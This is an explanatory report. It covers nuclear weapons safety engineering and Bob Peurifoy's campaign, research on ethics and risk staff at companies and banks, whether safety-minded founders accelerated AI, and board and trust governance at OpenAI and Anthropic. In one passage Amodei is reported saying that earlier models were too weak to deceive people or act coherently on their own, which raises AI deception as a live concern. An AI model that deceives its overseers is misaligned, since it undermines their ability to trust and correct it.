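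Testing a million bombs was impossible, so a group under Stan Spray burned and crushed components instead and found that they behaved unpredictably. Insulating material could conduct electricity once it charred, and solder that had melted and broken a circuit could flow back and reconnect it.

The engineers therefore looked for designs that would be safe without anyone having to predict what a fire would do. Their approach, called enhanced nuclear detonation safety, had three parts:

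- The weapon arms only on a signal so distinctive that a short circuit or lightning strike is extremely unlikely to imitate it.
- Strong barriers keep stray electricity away from the parts that set off the explosion.
- Some parts essential to the explosion are designed to fail in a fire before those barriers do.

Weaver, a Sandia engineer, says that such passive features let the laboratory claim one-in-a-million safety without nuclear tests. The claim is less certain than a figure based on a long accident record, because it depends on the engineers having thought of every way the barriers could fail, but it is much better supported than the old promise. Sandia and Los Alamos also recommended an explosive that was much less likely to go off in a crash or fire.

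### Peurifoy's campaign

Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. He read all the accident reports he could get and said they "scared the hell out of me". He required every new design to include the safety features, and he wanted the military to refit or retire its older weapons.

Peurifoy's own managers were the first to resist. Some said that refitting old weapons would imply Sandia had made mistakes, and would spend research money on weapons that were going to be replaced anyway. Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, then briefed a general at the Atomic Energy Commission, who did nothing. In late 1974 Fowler put their concerns in a formal letter, so that officials could no longer say they hadn't known. Don Cotter, a Pentagon official who had once worked at Sandia, replied, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe. Who do you guys think you are?"

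The government ordered a series of studies. Starting in 1975, Spray showed officials the burned circuit boards, and by 1990 the team had briefed about 5,000 people, many of them Sandia's own staff. Most listened politely, but the armed services stopped telling Peurifoy about accidents.

Peurifoy had far more success with new weapons, because they needed his signature to enter the stockpile and he would not sign for any that lacked the new devices. The first bomb with the devices entered service in 1976. By the late 1980s, newer designs had replaced most of the types that worried him. Peurifoy noted that the Air Force supported safety devices as long as they didn't require changes to its aircraft, extra work for crews or Air Force money. When the Strategic Air Command finally accepted locks, they required new control boxes in its cockpits. Peurifoy quietly had Sandia build the generator for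 his special arming signal into the same boxes.

Old weapons met none of the Air Force's conditions. Refitting each one cost roughly $100,000, and budget officials estimated that refitting the two most common Air Force bombs would cost $360 million. The Air Force could have afforded this, since in 1979 it planned to spend at least $10 billion on putting cruise missiles on its B-52s. That year the Pentagon agreed to some refits if they didn't take money from new weapons. Work on one of the two bombs began in 1984 and stopped a year later because the money had run out.

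In September 1980, a B-52 loaded with nuclear missiles caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The wind blew the flames away from the missiles. Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, told senators in 1988 that with a different wind the result might have been worse than Chernobyl. Many missiles of the same type, the SRAM-A, were still on alert bombers when he testified.

### How outsiders ended the delay

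In 1988 Peurifoy helped recruit Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer and White House adviser, to lead a review of weapons safety. Moe's report criticised the handling of the SRAM-A, but the officials he briefed did little about it. In the spring of 1989 Senator John Glenn happened to visit Sandia, where Peurifoy briefed him for half an hour. Glenn took the matter to the energy secretary, James Watkins. Watkins raised it with the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, and the immediate result was another study.

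The problem became public in May 1990. Energy Department officials told a Senate committee that all the weapons were now safe, but *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reported that testimony from the three laboratory directors undercut this claim. The Washington Post ran several articles on the weapons. In June Cheney temporarily took the SRAM-A off alert bombers, and in December he made the order permanent.

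Meanwhile, the House Armed Services Committee had asked the physicists Sidney Drell, Charles Townes and John Foster to investigate. Drell chaired the panel, and Foster had studied locks for the Joint Committee in 1960. Their report, *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, recorded that the government had already removed the missile, so the report can't have caused the first order. The panel mainly confirmed that Peurifoy had been right. It recommended the new safety features for the whole stockpile and complained that officials had left known problems unattended for at least a decade. The following year Ray Kidder, the Livermore physicist who had disputed his laboratory's case for testing, graded the safety of 30 types of weapon in *Nuclear warhead safety* (1991) and gave twelve the lowest grade, a D.

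By then the military had less reason to resist. The Cold War was ending, few unmodified weapons remained on bombers, and the Air Force said it would soon retire them anyway. The outside pressure probably sped up the SRAM-A's removal only slightly. Peurifoy had protected far more weapons, for far longer, through his sign-off on new designs.

Peurifoy might have found an outside ally sooner. Moe, who worked at the White House in the early 1970s, said that nobody from Sandia had approached him about the danger and that he would have reported it to his superiors. Peurifoy later said he regretted not having been braver. But resigning to campaign in public would have lost him his access to secret information and his power to refuse a signature. Staying also had drawbacks, and he apparently received a poor performance rating in 1989. Most of this story comes from Peurifoy and his allies, who had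 reason to present the military as stubborn, but the Drell panel's criticism supports their account of the delay.

### Whether safer weapons made large arsenals acceptable

The engineers' success may have made it easier to keep dangerous weapons. The locks on weapons in Europe are the best evidence for this objection. Kennedy had stopped sending weapons to the allies, and he resumed once he had a plan to lock them. He might have resumed anyway, because the allies and his own generals wanted the weapons, but the locks removed one of his reasons for waiting.

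The objection is weaker for accidents. The United States had already built a huge arsenal by 1968, when officials were still wrongly confident about its safety. Eisenhower had heard in a 1958 briefing that the chance of a nuclear explosion in a crash was "essentially zero". The arsenal seemed acceptable without better engineering, and Peurifoy's warnings made it look less safe than officials had claimed.

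A better criticism is that safety devices can distract people from changes that would reduce the danger more. The United States had 31 serious nuclear weapons accidents from 1950 to 1968 but only one in the following two decades, probably in large part because it stopped keeping armed bombers constantly in the air after the Thule crash. The overall risk depends on the number of accidents and the chance that each ends in an explosion, and Peurifoy's devices reduced only that chance. In the 1990s, the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns for disarmament, argued in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that the simplest way to reduce the remaining risk was to change how the military deployed weapons and to retire more of them.

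Safety also became an argument for new weapons work, including the laboratories' requests for more nuclear tests. In emails that Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019) excerpted after his death, Peurifoy listed "Safety must be improved" among the claims that weapons managers had used since the early 1990s to justify needless spending, and he disputed every one.

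## Studies of ethics and risk staff inside companies

Bob Peurifoy could keep an unsafe weapon out of the stockpile by refusing to sign for it. Few of the people technology companies hire to prevent harm have had that kind of power. Researchers have published well over a hundred studies of such staff since 2019, mostly about those who work in "AI ethics" or "responsible AI" and deal with problems like bias and privacy rather than catastrophe. Economists have also studied risk officers at banks, who had higher rank and whose success is easier to measure.

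### Winning over one team at a time

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people who handled ethics at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees, and observed their meetings. Nearly all said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. Their colleagues got good annual reviews for raising revenue, launching products and attracting clicks, so the ethics staff kept discussing how to add some measure of ethics to those reviews. One said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot, though this argument works only for harms that would cost the company money.

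The ethics staff were also unsure where in the company they belonged. Legal, policy, research and product departments all did related work, and it was unclear whether an ethics specialist should report to the chief technical officer or the chief executive. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, likewise treated this as a problem of culture and structure. They asked practitioners which arrangements helped or hindered them and what they would want instead.

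*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes the daily work in more detail. The researchers contacted over 150 people and interviewed 25, including four who worked in machine learning without specialising in ethics. Product teams were mostly friendly to the ethics staff, who could rarely require anything and so had to persuade each team separately. A man the researchers call Dave found out who had the most influence on a team and made sure they were there when he presented his results. A woman they call Kate avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help make a better product.

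These methods sometimes worked, but whether anyone fixed a problem depended heavily on who was on the team. Teams often asked for advice only when a product was nearly finished and any big change would delay the launch. Managers also wanted numbers. An intern called James had to look for proof that his company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it, and he never saw anyone find such proof. He had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. Staff who rely on personal relationships for influence may have to rebuild them after each reorganisation.

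Dave, who had started his company's work on AI ethics, eventually left. He expected to be the one who told teams to cancel a product just before launch, with no protection if they resented it. He thought this put too much pressure on people who were often too junior to make the decision.

Many people turned down an interview because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so we don't know whether those who agreed were unusually frustrated. The researchers also couldn't check whether any product became less harmful. They asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but the managers had no obvious reason to play down the ethics teams' work. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said that some of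 their recommendations had not been carried out.

A few of the people interviewed worked under stricter rules. Their companies required an assessment early in a product's development, and a committee had to approve any product marked as sensitive. Most of them liked this system because it caught problems that a busy team might have missed.

### From volunteers to formal jobs

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, individual enthusiasts did most of the responsible AI work. They found biased results by accident or started informal checks after talking to a colleague. From 2023 onwards, researchers more often found specialised jobs and regular procedures, and some staff had performance targets that included documenting their models' behaviour.

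A formal job doesn't necessarily bring authority. Studies of organisations in finance, recruitment and healthcare found that they often required fairness tests but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to carry them out. Deng and colleagues also conclude that many practitioners still lack training and that support from their organisations is uneven.

The review also shows that the evidence is one-sided. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two ran controlled experiments. Researchers have therefore learned a lot about what ethics staff think of their jobs but very little about how much harm those staff prevent. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they have good access to the industry but also a stake in how it is portrayed.

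It is uncertain how far these findings apply to staff who worry about catastrophe. Ethics staff usually review products that other people have built, whereas many safety researchers at AI companies help train the models. This makes the researchers harder to ignore and to count. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a data firm searched public profiles and identified 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of their employees. xAI did not reply, and the other three companies called the estimate too low but declined to give their own. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams. That may well be true, but if so, outsiders can't tell how many people could object to a release as part of their job.

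### Whether staff speak up

Many AI workers seem to keep some of their worries to themselves. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of respondents said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half said they had done so more than once.

The 82% figure is easy to misread because it covers concerns about accuracy and capability as well as safety, and counts anyone who held back even one concern, including a person who had raised twenty others. "AI workers" is also a much larger group than the staff of the few companies that train the most capable models. The reasons people gave for staying silent are more useful. Of those who had kept quiet, 42% feared that the industry would blacklist them and 40% feared losing shares, including shares they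 had not yet fully earned. The fear of losing shares fits the worry that a large shareholding makes it harder to argue for caution.

Staff may also avoid going public to keep their influence inside the company. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a US government-commissioned report for which staff at leading AI companies had spoken privately about this fear. Staff have since become bolder, at least internally. In September 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'* (The Irish Times) reported that some were urging top executives to pause development.

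Better data may come from AIWI, a non-profit that works on protections for AI employees. It worked with Coventry University to design an anonymous survey of staff at six companies about what stops people from raising concerns and how their employers handle the concerns they do raise. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so the survey includes trivia questions that only an insider is likely to get right.

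AIWI also reviewed the cases of six publicly named whistleblowers and found that the company changed something every time. Like other lists of well-known whistleblowers, this one probably leaves out most whistleblowers who were ignored.

### Risk officers at American banks

Banks offer a better test of results, because losses show up in their accounts and share prices. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) tested whether bank holding companies (firms that own one or more banks) with stronger risk managers took less risk before the 2008 financial crisis and lost less during it. They studied the 74 largest publicly listed American ones, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets.

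The researchers used the companies' annual filings to build an index of how strong risk management was at each one. Part of the index measured the chief risk officer's standing: whether the company had such an officer, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The rest measured whether the directors on the board's risk committee had worked in banking and how often the committee met. A well-paid officer presumably finds it easier to refuse a trader, and an experienced board is more likely to understand a warning.

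Companies that scored high in 2006 held fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis. They also traded fewer derivatives and had a smaller share of bad loans in 2007 and 2008, and their stock did slightly better. Bank regulators had noticed that well-managed institutions began to act as early as 2006, while they could still sell mortgage securities fairly easily.

Ellul and Yerramilli then followed the companies from 2000 to 2008. One of their measures was tail risk, the average fall in a company's shares on the stock market's worst 5% of days. When a company's index rose by one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, its tail risk the next year was 0.62 standard deviations lower, which is a large difference. The 2013 journal version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* covered 1995 to 2010 and again found lower tail risk, along with higher returns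 on assets.

### Whether careful banks just hire stronger risk officers

A cautious bank might both avoid risky loans and appoint a powerful risk officer, so the two could be correlated even if the officer has no effect. Comparisons between AI companies have the same problem.

Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with part of this problem by comparing each company with itself over time. If a company has always been cautious, its caution can't explain why its risk fell after it strengthened risk management. They also controlled for changes that affected all the companies in a given year, and for size, profits and the chief executive's incentives.

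But a company's attitude can change. For example, a new chief executive might promote the risk officer and also decide, without consulting him, to sell the riskiest mortgages. The index would rise and the risk would fall, but the officer would not have caused the fall. To reduce this problem, the researchers used data from at least three years earlier to predict each company's index, and found that the predicted part was still related to current risk. This method assumes that the older data are related to current risk only through the index, which statistical tests can support but not prove.

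The bias could also make risk officers look less effective than they are, because banks that take more risk have more reason to hire a strong one.

This evidence that internal controls can reduce risk is better than the evidence from the interviews, though it can't show how much any individual officer contributed. The index combines the officer's standing with the board's attention to risk, and an officer's high pay may partly reflect a chief executive who was already willing to listen. A bank that appointed a risk officer only because the law required it might not get the same benefit. *Risk governance*, a later study of American banks after regulators had raised their standards, found that banks performed better when their boards adopted practices for deciding how much risk to accept. This could also be because better-run banks were more likely to adopt those practices.

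The bank study measured risk to the banks' own shareholders. The stock market rewarded companies with strong controls, so a risk officer could argue that caution served the owners. A safety researcher at an AI company is often trying to prevent harm to people outside it, and doing so may cost the owners money. She also can't point to a long record of losses, as a bank's risk officer can.

### Conditions that help staff succeed

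The interviews help explain why staff fail, while the bank study measured results but not how individual decisions were made. Both suggest that support from the top matters. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed named lack of leadership support as their main problem, and the bank index largely measures whether a company gave risk management senior people and the board's time.

Reporting lines also matter, because a warning does little good if it stops with a manager whose bonus depends on the launch. Some AI companies' published rules are vague about this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Nvidia, a chip maker that also develops AI models, 10% for how it reports risk to senior managers and the board, because its framework only briefly mentioned keeping the "correct stakeholders" informed. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit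 function* (2025) proposes in-house auditors who would examine the whole organisation. Outside checks currently focus on a few technical dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and largely miss the risks of a company using a powerful model internally before release.

The evidence that staff need the power to stop a release comes mainly from the interviews and from cases like Peurifoy's, because the bank index did not record whether a risk officer could block a trade. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that every AI company should say publicly who can stop the training or release of a model, and whether that decision would hold if competitors carried on. It compares this power to the one used in a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station holds the launch without anyone having to be persuaded. But a company can replace an employee who says no too often, so the power is worth little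 unless the board protects whoever uses it.

Staff need less power if they are involved early. Several of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed had redirected a product while it was still an idea and easy to change. Asking for the same change a week before launch would have needed a senior executive's support.

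## Whether safety-minded founders and researchers sped up AI

Safety-minded people helped found OpenAI and Anthropic, and some of them developed methods that made AI products popular. Critics accuse them of helping to start the race they feared, much as Belfield says the atomic scientists did.

### OpenAI's founding and the 2017 grant

When it launched in December 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit that would develop AI to benefit humanity without needing to make money. Its founders said it was hard to predict how much AI could "damage society if built or used incorrectly", according to The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015). They also argued that once human-level AI was close, the world would need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

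The founders also wanted many people to share in the technology. The 2015 press release, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website leaves out "safely", which is strange for a company worried about safety, but we can't infer much from one missing word.

OpenAI hired some people who were already working on AI elsewhere. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) noted that one of them, Ilya Sutskever, was a deep-learning expert at Google. His move gave Google a competitor without adding a researcher to the field.

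In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Holden Karnofsky then ran, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined the board. The foundation expected to do more good through the partnership than through the money. OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion, but the non-profit eventually received only a little over $130 million in donations, so the grant was a large part of its early income. Microsoft's investment in 2019 was far larger, at $1 billion.

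The grant money probably sped up OpenAI's work slightly. The grant may also have reassured safety-minded researchers that OpenAI was a respectable place to work. The board seat's effect is much harder to judge, because outsiders can't see which proposals a director talked his colleagues out of.

### Scaling laws and GPT-3

The best evidence that safety-minded people sped up AI is their own account. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that several of the company's future founders developed "scaling laws" in 2019. These formulas predict how much a model will improve as its size and training data increase. Partly because of these results, the same team led OpenAI's effort to train GPT-3, which Anthropic calls arguably the first modern large language model.

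Scaling laws made it easier to justify spending a lot of money on a model, because managers could estimate beforehand how much better it would be. People who worried about AI also learned from them that it was likely to improve quickly.

Other researchers were close behind. In 2017 a team at the Chinese company Baidu reported similar regularities, and researchers at Google invented the transformer, the type of network that GPT-3 uses. Somebody else would probably have trained a very large language model within a few years. Several companies announced larger models about a year after GPT-3 came out, but they had seen it work, so we can't tell how long they would have taken without it.

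### Training on human feedback

In 2017 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues there and at DeepMind published a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which training rewards what people prefer. People compared pairs of short video clips, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the system was trained to earn high scores from that model. With about 900 choices, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. The safety researchers were interested in the method because nobody can write a formula for good behaviour, or even for a good backflip.

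OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3. In its 2022 tests, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, also trained on human feedback, and the commercial boom followed.

Christiano defended the research in early 2023. He argued that it was the simplest approach to alignment that might work, so researchers had to try it before they could study harder cases, where people can't tell whether an answer is good. He also thought it had little effect on profits at the time, because a model trained to imitate good examples written by people is nearly as useful as one trained with this method. He argued that companies would have adopted the method anyway as it became more valuable, and that if researchers had held it back, people would have underestimated AI for longer and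 then faced a more sudden change.

Anthropic also counts the method as safety research, and says its later work, such as getting models to criticise their own answers, would have been impossible without it. It adds that developers have a reason to invest in alignment if it makes models more valuable. Critics complain about this commercial value. They say the method made chatbots pleasant enough for millions of people to use, which attracted the investors who paid for much more powerful models.

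OpenAI's tests only partly support Christiano's claim. Models trained only to imitate written examples did better than the original GPT-3, but worse than models that had also learned from feedback. Much of the improvement was therefore possible without his method, though "nearly as useful" slightly overstates how well the imitation-only models did.

Google's behaviour suggests that OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT mattered more than the training method. Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not released it as a product for the general public. About ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google announced a chatbot based on LaMDA, so it clearly already had most of the technology. Without ChatGPT, Google might have waited another year or perhaps longer, but it might also have waited only a few months, because start-ups were working on chatbots too.

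### Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier

According to PBS News, Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start the company in 2021 because they thought OpenAI didn't take safety seriously enough. They worried about AI companies racing one another, so they had to explain why another AI company was needed.

Their main argument was that safety researchers need to work with models near the frontier, meaning the most capable ones anybody has built. In *Core views*, Anthropic gave four reasons:

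- The most serious dangers may appear only in systems with nearly human abilities.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model corrects its own answers using a list of written principles, which a small model can't do well.
- Researchers need to find out how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, it will probably take experiments on large models to prove it.

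Anthropic admitted that this research might speed up the release of dangerous technology. But it thought that if careful researchers were too cautious, they would be stuck with models far behind the ones that mattered. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the document, Matuschak found this unpersuasive. He objected that it didn't discuss the founders', funders' and employees' enormous incentives to speed up, or explain why other companies would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

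Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answers the second objection much as Karnofsky does, by pointing to companies' competition over reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he hopes that Anthropic's example will start a "race to the top" in safety. He described one way this works in a second essay that November. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

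The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices to seem like a good fit. His main objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to do the same. He points out that a company can set a good example from second place, as Amodei admits.

Anthropic doesn't need to be ahead of everyone else to do the research or set a good example. In June 2026 it gave a further argument for being ahead. It said that slowing down would be good, but that if this "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically, it could leave everyone less safe". The columnist Olson quotes this in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* and calls the reasoning circular. She asks why a sudden leap in AI's abilities would be safer just because it happened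 at Anthropic.

One possible answer is that a company in the lead has time to stop and make its models safe at the most dangerous moment, but only for as long as its lead lasts. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A few months is little time to solve a problem that researchers have worked on for years.

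### From holding Claude back to taking the lead

At first Anthropic did hold back. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It also kept most of its capabilities research secret so that others could not use it. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023, after ChatGPT narrowed the gap between Claude and what people could already use.

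Anthropic held Claude back in the summer of 2022. If it had released Claude then, the AI boom might have started up to six months earlier. This is one of the few cases in which a safety-minded company probably slowed the race. It also shows that one company's restraint can gain only a little time, since OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

At least one early investor came away from talks with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not release models more capable than its rivals'. Some employees later said this had been a priority but never a promise. That restraint had ended by March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it beat competing models on most common tests. By September 2026, Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race", according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic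 and OpenAI dominated the field and that others would struggle to catch up.

That month Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He said a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could not have learned much from extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn so much from today's models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

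If Amodei is right, it matters when the speed-up happened. Researchers would still have had the same number of years to study dangerous models if GPT-3 and everything after it came a year early, though governments and the public would have had less time to prepare. But a company that speeds up progress today shortens the period in which he thinks safety research is most useful. By his reasoning, Anthropic's actions since it took the lead need more justification than its founders' work at OpenAI.

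### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic employee, has made this charge from direct experience. He joined in October 2024, worked on training Claude to use computers and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He resigned in the late summer of 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company made the world better. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh 2026), dated 26 November and updated on 1 December, he argues that Anthropic's good intentions helped to lead it astray.

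If employees believe that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises on safety. Zarkesh says the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards AI that improves itself as desirable. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September, described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race" (Fortune, 2026).

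Zarkesh thinks Anthropic sped up the race by making its own models more powerful, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese companies, which could train their models on Claude's answers (a technique called distillation). He worries more about the effect on cooperation. Anthropic justifies its lead by saying it doesn't trust anyone else to lead, which gives its staff a reason to think badly of their competitors. He didn't fully notice this attitude in himself until he had left.

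He also praises Anthropic's alignment research, its work on regulation and its efforts to tell people about the risks, and he calls its recent concessions meaningful sacrifices. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes these concessions: Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects.

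Zarkesh saw Anthropic's culture from inside, so he is a good witness to how his colleagues justified their decisions. He is less able to judge how fast Google or OpenAI would have moved without Anthropic, and he offers no estimate. His claim about cooperation is also hard to assess because Anthropic may have had good reasons for its distrust. In IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese news report on the letter, he grants that the distrust has historical reasons but says he had been too prejudiced against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

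Zarkesh's main example of good faith is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. AI companies normally guard these figures closely, and a shared measure could help them agree on a speed limit. Zarkesh concedes that perplexity is a rough guide to danger and that publishing it may suit OpenAI commercially. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish report, OpenAI's chief scientist also accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't check them because they come from OpenAI's own code.

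Amodei published his defence of Anthropic's strategy on 30 November, the day before Zarkesh updated the letter. He wrote that Anthropic had made many mistakes but had often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record supported the strategy. Zarkesh doubts that Anthropic can lead by example when it has alienated the companies it wants to influence. But OpenAI has followed Anthropic's example at least once. In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with almost the same access as employees, and OpenAI soon promised the same. thezvi says that neither company has given evaluators all the access it promised, partly because both companies want to protect trade secrets.

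Cooperation with China has gone worse. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The hawkishness Zarkesh complains about may explain some of this hostility, but a state newspaper might have attacked any American proposal for a slowdown.

### How much time was lost

Amodei justifies carrying on by arguing that other companies would build powerful AI regardless. In *On The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), thezvi criticised him for using this to rule out doing very much about the race. Amodei's reasoning is the replaceability argument applied to a whole company, and it has the same flaw of overlooking that others might have taken longer, even if they would have built the same thing eventually.

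It seems plausible that OpenAI sped up AI by a year or two in the early years. It trained a very large language model before others were willing to, and then released a chatbot when Google had not released its own. But Google had the computing power, the researchers and the transformer, so it is hard to believe that progress would have stopped for a decade without OpenAI. We also can't attribute all of the speed-up to people worried about safety, since some of OpenAI's founders and investors would probably have backed an AI company for ordinary reasons.

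Anthropic's own effect is harder to estimate. American companies are only a few months apart, so without Anthropic its rivals would probably have reached the same level soon. But they may be that close partly because they are hurrying to keep up with it. Anthropic also slowed its rivals by employing many researchers who would otherwise have worked for them, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Even if Anthropic brought progress forward by only three months, a six-week delay would undo at most half of that, and less if its competitors didn't slow down too.

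Anthropic's defenders say that in return the company has produced better safety research, published safety policies that other companies imitated, and put pressure on rivals to behave well. Some of this would have happened without the company, because its safety researchers could have worked elsewhere, though perhaps with weaker models or less support from managers. Researchers can count papers and compare the dates of policies, but they can't measure how much a paper lowers the chance of a catastrophe or how much a lost month raises it. So someone who thinks Anthropic has done more good than harm is relying on a judgement about how hard alignment is and how well people would have used the extra time.

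Google must have records of why it didn't release LaMDA in 2021 and what it planned to do in 2023. Those records could help researchers estimate how much later the AI boom would have started without OpenAI. If Google's plans for 2023 included a public chatbot, OpenAI started the boom only slightly early.

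## Safety teams, safety policies and board power at AI companies

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected commercial pressure, so they designed boards that did not answer only to investors. The companies later added safety teams and published safety policies. These arrangements can keep working after the people who made them leave, but they matter only if the company keeps to them when doing so conflicts with its commercial interests. By late 2026, most of them had been tested in this way at least once.

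### The board that fired Sam Altman

In 2023 a non-profit board still controlled OpenAI, and its duty was to humanity, not investors. On 17 November four of the six directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave the staff no examples.

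Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, quickly offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. By Monday evening, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the firing. By Wednesday Altman was back, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had fired him still on the board.

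The letter doesn't show that nine in ten employees thought the board was wrong about Altman. The directors had given them only one vague sentence of explanation. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the firing put that sale in doubt. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, but the directors didn't share it with the staff that weekend.

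It is also unclear how much the dispute was about safety. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the firing for the new board concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Both accounts can be true, because the directors could hardly oversee safety if they didn't believe the chief executive, even though they weren't trying to stop a particular dangerous model.

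OpenAI's directors had more formal power than almost any other insider in this history. Bob Peurifoy could only refuse to sign for a bomb, but his refusals worked because nobody could take the design to a rival manufacturer. OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive but could not make researchers work for his successor, and within three days those researchers had somewhere else to go. Belfield had hoped that AI workers would use their ability to leave to restrain their employers, but OpenAI's staff used it against the directors who were trying to restrain the company.

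The OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman in November 2023 might have done better if they had explained themselves and won over senior staff first. The attempt probably left safety-minded people with less power, since three of them lost their board seats. The new board set up a Safety and Security Committee in 2024 that can delay a release, but outsiders can't easily see how often it has disagreed with management.

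### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has a different safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors, while the founders effectively control the other three seats. Tangermann (2026) writes instead, in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, that the founders have reserved majority control of the board. NPR's account is more specific, but even on that account the trust is not secure, because the seven founders can dissolve it if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them.

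Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if Anthropic's trustees wanted to hold back a model for more tests, the founders and employees could ally against them. That is roughly what happened at OpenAI, and Anthropic's staff have far more money at stake than OpenAI's did. After Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, its 5,300 employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion. But a single founder could save the trust by objecting, which is a stronger position than Toner or McCauley had at OpenAI.

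The trust does not seem to have fought the managers in public so far. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, pointed out that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day decisions. A former employee doubted that the trust had any meaningful power.

### The superalignment team's computing power

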